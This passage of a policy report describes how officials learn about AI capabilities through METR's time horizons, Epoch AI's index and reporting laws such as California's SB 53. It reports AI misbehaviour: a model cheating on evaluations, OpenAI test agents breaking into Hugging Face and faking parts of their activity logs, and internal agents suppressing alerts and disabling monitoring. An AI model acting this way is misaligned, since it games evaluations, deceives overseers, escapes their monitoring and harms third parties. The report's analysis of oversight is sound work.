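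Events have also narrowed the range. By November 2026, the best models could already do programming tasks a working week long, beyond the "hours" of the stalled scenario, though they had not passed that limit in work that depends on judgment. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives, models would reach month-long programming tasks in the summer of 2027. The third scenario doesn't expect work of that length until 2030, though it expects it across many professions.

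*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticized the first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. It argued that a reliable system isn't necessarily safe, because safety also depends on the setting in which people use it. Bengio and colleagues partly address this in the second edition, which includes material on institutions and on how societies can absorb harm from AI, but they also dropped several social questions when they narrowed the scope.

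The narrower scope also invites the opposite complaint, that a document about emerging risks makes AI look more dangerous than it is. Someone who reads only the risk chapters could get that impression. But the writers openly acknowledge their focus, and their advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI hype. The capability chapter lists so many failures that it is more likely to make readers underrate the models of late 2026 than overrate them.

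The report is also harder to turn into news than a chart with one rising line. MIT Technology Review covered METR's November update the day it came out, while the Australian news agency AAP carried the second edition's launch as a press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This may matter little for a reference work aimed at officials, as long as someone in each government reads it and tells the minister about it. It matters more for legislators with few staff, who are unlikely to come across a 220-page report unless a newspaper or a constituent mentions it.

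## Independent organizations that turn trend data into advice

A minister can read a line chart much faster than a 220-page report. METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best known in AI, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it constantly on X, often to argue that AI will soon replace many office workers. METR and Epoch AI collect results from many models over several years, so their charts can show whether AI is still improving. But the charts also reduce a lot of testing to one number, which officials can easily misread if they don't know how the testers got it.

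### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks that a computer can check, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

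METR then gives the tasks to a model that has tools, and runs each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success *P* from the time *t* that a task takes a human:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length *t* at which the formula gives a success probability of one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two is the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the curve reaches 80 percent, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

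The table below applies the formula to two hypothetical models. Model A has a horizon of one hour, Model B comes out a year later with a horizon of eight hours, and *β* is 1 for both.

| Time the task takes a skilled human | Model A succeeds (invented) | Model B succeeds (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 3% | 20% |

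Model A's 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes and Model B's is two hours. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which over 12 months is a doubling time of four months. With real models, METR fits a trend line through the results of many releases instead of comparing two.

GPT-5's time horizon falls from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success to 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Putting both numbers into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.8. By that curve, GPT-5 had roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours.

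METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, although many uses would need one. Measuring it would take far more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. According to Faisal, it was about 3.6 months by November.

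METR chose an exponential trend because it fits the data much better than a straight line. It sees no sign that growth is slowing but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. The chart is therefore good evidence that AI had not stalled by a given date but weak evidence about what will happen two years later.

### How METR ran out of hard tasks

| Model | Date of result | Time horizon at 50% success |
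|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes, later revised to 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week, on new tasks |

In its January revision, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger set was soon inadequate, because the margin of error on METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's true horizon might have been less than a working day or more than a working week. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally and that the task set was nearly saturated.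 Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which is why METR warned in May about results above that length.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely because of cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

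METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set with much longer tasks, which are harder to time. If three people each try a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates, as Faisal reports, so the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is based on weaker measurements than the two-hour figure for GPT-5.

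METR publishes its analysis code and data, and outsiders have used them to check its results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much it matters that METR treats its human task times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this remains untested.

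Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes in 2023, and by early 2025 the best models had passed 30 minutes, so some of the growth METR measured then may reflect the scale it used. The scale can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already over two hours.

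An official who needs one fact from METR's chart should use the doubling time, which has held up better under these checks than any single model's time horizon.

### How Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI is best known for tracking the resources used to develop AI. In 2024 it estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of training the most expensive ones had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Cost rose more slowly partly because newer chips do more work per dollar. Developers now disclose little about how they train their models, so estimates for recent ones are rougher. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to capability, because better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount.

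Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability by combining results from many benchmarks. Averaging the scores would not work, because 60 percent on an easy test may reflect less ability than 10 percent on a hard one, and developers rarely run every model on every test.

Two models that never took the same exam can be compared through a third model that shares an exam with each. Suppose, with invented figures, that Model A scores 60 percent and Model B scores 90 percent on an old exam. Model B and a newer Model C then take a harder exam and score 10 and 50 percent. On the old exam, B's odds of answering correctly are 9 to 1 and A's are 1.5 to 1, so B's are six times as high. On the hard exam, C's odds are nine times B's. If both exams separate strong models from weak ones equally well, C's odds on any question are 54 times A's. Epoch AI makes this kind of estimate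 for all the models and benchmarks together, and allows for some benchmarks separating models more sharply than others. CAISI uses a related method to compare Chinese and American models.

The index stays useful when an old benchmark saturates, because newer ones measure the top of the scale. But a single score hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A procurement officer who relied on the overall ranking to buy a coding tool would choose the wrong model.

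The points also have no everyday meaning. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has a scale for AI on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. Without one, he says, neither "improving exponentially" nor "hitting a wall" has a clear meaning.

In 2026, METR used Epoch AI's index to study how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and it found that since October 2025 they had advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's own contribution to the research. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Within the index, "twice the rate" has a definite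 meaning, because a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Lewis's objection applies to the conclusion that the models are becoming useful, or dangerous, twice as fast.

Epoch AI has also looked for a general acceleration and found speedups on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these subjects, computers can check answers, and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI found no speedup on a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to rule one out.

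### How the findings reach government

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on research, investment, benchmarks, jobs and policy. CSET, the Georgetown research center, has strong expertise on China and translates Chinese policy documents that few American officials could otherwise read. RAND runs research centers for the Defense Department and other agencies, so officials can commission it to answer specific questions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, writes memos with recommendations for the US government.

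After President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, Rosen and O'Brien wrote in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the order advances several recommendations from IAPS's recent memo *After Mythos*. That doesn't show that the memo influenced the order, since security agencies had their own reasons to want early access to models after Mythos. IAPS also wanted the government to go further than the order by assessing models that companies use only internally, and by looking beyond hacking to biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

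Courses reach fewer people but give them time to ask questions. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes the institute's first course for Congress, which brought 25 staff members from both parties and both chambers to campus for three days. The course covered the economy, data privacy, deepfakes, health care and competition with China. The computer scientist Percy Liang warned that competition was making companies more secretive about their models, which is still useful to know. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson said his study of hundreds of jobs had found none in which machine learning could do every task. ChatGPT came out three months later, so staff who attended only that year would have had to update much of what they learned about capabilities. HAI runs the course annually, but this helps only if offices keep sending people.

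A finding can reach many more readers when an official document cites it, but some of its meaning may get lost. The International AI Safety Report states in its one-page list that agents can "reliably" complete half-hour programming tasks. The half hour is probably METR's 25-minute figure for GPT-5, rounded up. METR's figure was for an 80% success rate, but the list, which is the page a busy minister is most likely to read, omits this rate.

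These organizations and governments also share methods and tools. AISI used METR's method to calculate its time horizons for hacking, and in January 2026 METR moved its tests to Inspect, a testing tool that AISI develops. This makes their results easier to compare, but a flaw in a shared method or tool could affect both organizations.

### What officials get wrong about the numbers

Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review said people often misinterpret METR's original chart because its measures are complex. METR addresses several common mistakes on its website.

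| Common reading of a two-hour horizon | What METR's figure supports |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for two hours | The tasks take a skilled human about two hours. Agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster |
| The model can do any task of up to two hours | It succeeds about half the time at that length, and it also fails some shorter tasks |
| The model can do two hours of any office job | METR mostly tests software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields |
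| The model can replace an experienced employee for two hours | The human times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project |

Experts make some of these mistakes too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its data straight from METR, but it describes a model's result as the longest task the model can complete. Actual results have no such clear cutoff. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

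METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the method, cautioned that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly simple computer work, such as that of a remote assistant, and that it was unclear what their rapid improvement meant for the real world.

Companies also make broader claims than their benchmark scores support. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), HAI's guide for policymakers, recommends working out exactly what someone is claiming, then what the test measured, and then whether the two match. A claim about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, needs much less evidence than a claim about an abstract quality such as intelligence.

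Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Even experts with PhDs answer only 65 percent of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that a high score might support:

- **The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.** GPQA mostly supports this.
- **The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences.** This needs more evidence, such as tests in medicine and engineering and questions without a list of answers to choose from.
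- **The model can reason in general at graduate level.** GPQA largely fails to support this, because it doesn't test reasoning outside science.

They also warn that a poor match between a test and the claim based on it could lead to a false sense of security or to needless restrictions, because the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmarks to help classify models by risk. They want developers of AI for critical uses, such as health care, to state which claims their tests support and why.

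The guide gives officials a good way to question a sales pitch, but it can also be misused. A claim may be true even if a particular test doesn't support it, and someone who believes AI has stalled could use the three steps to dismiss one result after another. Salaudeen and colleagues also warned against concluding from success on olympiad problems that a model had reached expert-level mathematical reasoning. That warning was sound in September 2025, but a year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was helping to solve long-standing open problems, which is much better evidence of such reasoning. Officials therefore need to repeat the check when new results arrive.

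Naam (2026) criticized METR's chart the day after its November update. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released on real work inside their companies. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that the length of tasks that models could handle at OpenAI had grown much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart implied. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

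Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. He reconstructed the longer horizons from Epoch AI's index, and METR did not measure them. Real requests can fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or a missing file, and these failures greatly shorten an 80 percent horizon. If 15 percent of requests to the invented Model B failed for such reasons, its 80 percent horizon would drop from two hours to 30 minutes. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received.

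Still, an official deciding whether to deploy AI in a benefits office has to plan for unclear instructions and missing files, so Naam's figures are the better guide. METR's chart is more useful for tracking how quickly models gain skills that a computer can check, including many of those needed for hacking. Both can be right, and neither is evidence that AI has stopped improving.

METR has begun to test models on work that a computer can't grade. Models are improving at it, although METR's staff found that none of the evaluations they designed were useful. Faisal reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". METR has too few of these tasks to plot a reliable trend yet.

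### Who pays these groups and who lets them in

METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing. RAND earns much of its income from government contracts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave CSET $55 million to launch in 2019 and has paid for much of Epoch AI's work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund the foundation, which considers advanced AI a serious danger. Critics suspect that the groups it funds are more likely to produce findings that support this view.

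A list of donors isn't enough for an official to rule out bias, but open data helps. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could use it to test METR's conclusions without METR's permission. They found problems with individual time horizons but not with the conclusion that AI is improving fast. Epoch AI also published Hong's finding that no model met its standard for an employee, which a group trying to exaggerate AI's abilities would have had little reason to do.

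Funding from AI companies has caused problems too. OpenAI paid for much of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems in it. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI so that it could check the company's results.

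Developers also gain influence by granting access to their private data. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR see extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its own pace of progress.

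METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It could also share its overall conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

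METR has also publicly disagreed with the company that gave it access, which a group that cared only about keeping that access would have had reason to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

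Limited time and staff can distort the picture even without pressure from a company. METR needs at least one to two weeks to produce a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the best models. In the summer of 2026 it had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and their absence from the chart did not reflect how good they were. Theo Bearman of IAPS notes that outside testers have sometimes had too little time with a model to reach firm conclusions. He wants the US government to set standards for giving qualified outsiders access, because the June order appears to give them no part in its classified benchmarking.

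## What the law makes developers tell governments

METR saw Anthropic's private data only because Anthropic agreed. Reporting laws require developers to file certain documents, even if the contents are unfavorable, and developers can face financial penalties for false statements. The US federal government imposed a reporting requirement in 2023 and dropped it 15 months later. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed reporting laws. These laws mainly concern risk, so legislators who want to know how capable the newest models are have to infer it from documents that companies write for another purpose.

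### A federal duty that lasted 15 months

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train, meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the requirement covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications) to train. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.

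The companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Officials could therefore have learned about a model while its developer was still training it.

The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed requiring quarterly reports that September, but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of what companies file under it, so outsiders can't judge how useful the filings were. Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, relies on developers to participate voluntarily.

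### Why California chose disclosure

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have made frontier developers work out whether their products could cause mass deaths, undergo a yearly outside audit and keep a "kill switch". Eight of the state's members of Congress had told Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical".

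Newsom had a group of academics study the question, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It argues that because developers know far more than anyone else about their models, a government that writes rules without learning what they know will probably write bad ones. One of its historical examples is the tobacco industry, which for years hid evidence from the public that smoking is harmful. The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state could check them through outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports. The group also advised lawmakers to use other measures along with computing power when deciding which developers to cover.

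Senator Scott Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, along these lines, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to the law, explains its purpose through an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure should ease the dilemma by producing evidence while they decide. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes disclosure as information infrastructure for future AI policy. If that is the purpose, it is fair to judge SB 53 by what lawmakers learn from it.

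### What developers must file in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are "large" frontier developers and have more duties. Most private filings go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

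| Document | Who must produce it | What it must contain | Who gets it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | How the company sets danger thresholds for capabilities, tests for them, limits risks and manages internal use | The public; the company must review it yearly and explain any material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The public, no later than release |
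| Internal-use summary | Large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved | Cal OES within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

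A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law does not require any of these documents to describe how capable a model is in general. A developer with revenue below $500 million could comply by publishing a page with its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must summarize its tests for catastrophic risks. The summary may reveal a good deal about the model's abilities in hacking or biology, but it could omit a large improvement in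 mathematics or office work. In practice, the leading developers publish much longer documents, called system cards, which the law accepts instead. An official could check whether AI has improved by comparing a company's last two system cards, if the company ran the same tests both times.

Companies may redact trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

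### Models that only their makers use

The internal-use summaries matter most for learning about the strongest models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only by the company's own staff therefore needs no report, however capable it is.

Suppose a developer starts using a new model for its own research in January and sells it to the public in August. The transparency report is due in August. By then, on the default schedule, Cal OES should have received two summaries covering internal use, the first at least four months before release. Those summaries are the only regular filings under California law from which the state would learn anything about the model in that period.

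The requirement has gaps. The company must summarize "any assessment" it makes, so a company that does few assessments has little to report. However, the company must explain in its published framework how it manages risks from internal use, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The company can also choose a schedule other than quarterly. And because the summaries cover catastrophic risk, a company could truthfully report that the risk is low without mentioning that its model now writes most of its research code.

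Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. The law allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. That provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and neither does the one that creates a yearly report to legislators. State legislators therefore have no set way to see the only regular filing about unreleased models. Late amendments took internal-use assessments out of the public reports, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

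The legislature said it made the information confidential because releasing it could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That justifies keeping detailed attack methods from the public, but it is a weaker reason for denying legislators even a short account of how capable the companies' internal models have become.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. According to the committee's analysis, the late amendments removed contractors from this protection. Employees' reports, like the incident reports that any member of the public may file, give the government information that doesn't depend on the company's own account. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

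### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition of an amendment negotiated between the legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws use the same computing threshold. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but this excludes hardly any leading model, since New Yorkers use them all. New York also exempts universities engaged in research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

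New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience examining companies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these laws and in similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Similar laws mean less paperwork for companies, but a weakness in California's definitions may recur in other states' laws.

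The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before it is finished, as the US Commerce Department could under Biden's order. The developer must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

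A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report must describe the model's capabilities, document the company's evaluations, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and include any reports by independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

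| Regime | Training threshold | Deadline for incidents | Who receives private filings | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | None; ongoing reporting | US Commerce Department | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Cal OES | Frameworks, transparency reports and, from 2027, yearly anonymized incident data |
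| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | Summaries, where managing the risk requires them |

The AI Office should get the fullest evidence about capabilities, in a fairly uniform format. But its officials must protect confidential information, so members of the European Parliament depend on what the office chooses to pass on. California's public documents contain less, but legislative aides anywhere can read them.

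### What had arrived by the end of 2026

The public documents have made companies' promises easier to follow. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons.

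It is harder to tell whether developers are submitting the confidential filings. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Other legislators probably couldn't tell either.

The committee had met to discuss the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the members that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

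- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face incident injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last category could apply. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deception. The law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the state might have argued that the incident qualified, although KQED states that the law excludes this kind of test. The state would also have had to show a materially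 higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to measure one.

A later case fits the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This happened during ordinary use, not in a test. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES, because the law keeps such reports out of public records.

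Under the law, officials "may" pass incident reports on to legislators and the governor, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. This is weaker than CalMatters (2025) suggested before the law took effect, when it reported that the state would share the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since obtained much more by investigating. On November 16 he sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has found, and that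 OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. Even if a court rejects the claims, these numbers are a reason to think a subpoena is a better source than a reporting duty with such narrow definitions.

Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of incidents. If the office reads the law as Snow did, the first summary may list few incidents or none for a year in which one company acknowledged more than 80. A legislator who sees only the total could easily conclude that there were few problems.

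### Weaknesses of the filings and what defenders reply

Developers write these documents about themselves. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines this problem in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which is based partly on the state laws. A company would write the framework and the report and choose what to withhold, under exceptions Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The proposal includes a yearly audit, but the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Khan suggests setting a fixed list of contents, filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

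Defenders of SB 53 can point out that a legally required statement is more credible than a blog post. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But the penalties are small, because the legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which gives developers a much stronger incentive to answer the AI Office's questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" without stronger safeguards.

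Companies will also tend to read vague terms in their own favor. Khan compares the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues, however, that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior, so lawmakers should collect information first and write precise rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's report also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

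This is a good defense of loose rules about risk assessment, where the science is unsettled. It works less well for incidents, because developers don't need a new standard to recognize that a model has broken into another company's servers. Lawmakers can be more specific here. The EU's Code, for example, sets a five-day deadline for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

The state also needs people who can assess the filings critically. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* presents a portal through which developers and members of the public can submit reports, and the office must review the developers' incident reports. The office has no AI testing institute of its own to check whether a company is right that a model poses little risk. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and decide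 how to sort incident reports. The state is recruiting specialists, including one of their coauthors, Michael Chen, who has since joined Cal OES, but it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. Another coauthor has moved to Anthropic, and one of their advisers has moved to OpenAI.

The computing threshold may also miss capable models. Critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold could cover routine work while missing smaller models that achieve worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When Newsom vetoed that bill, he similarly wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a computing threshold.

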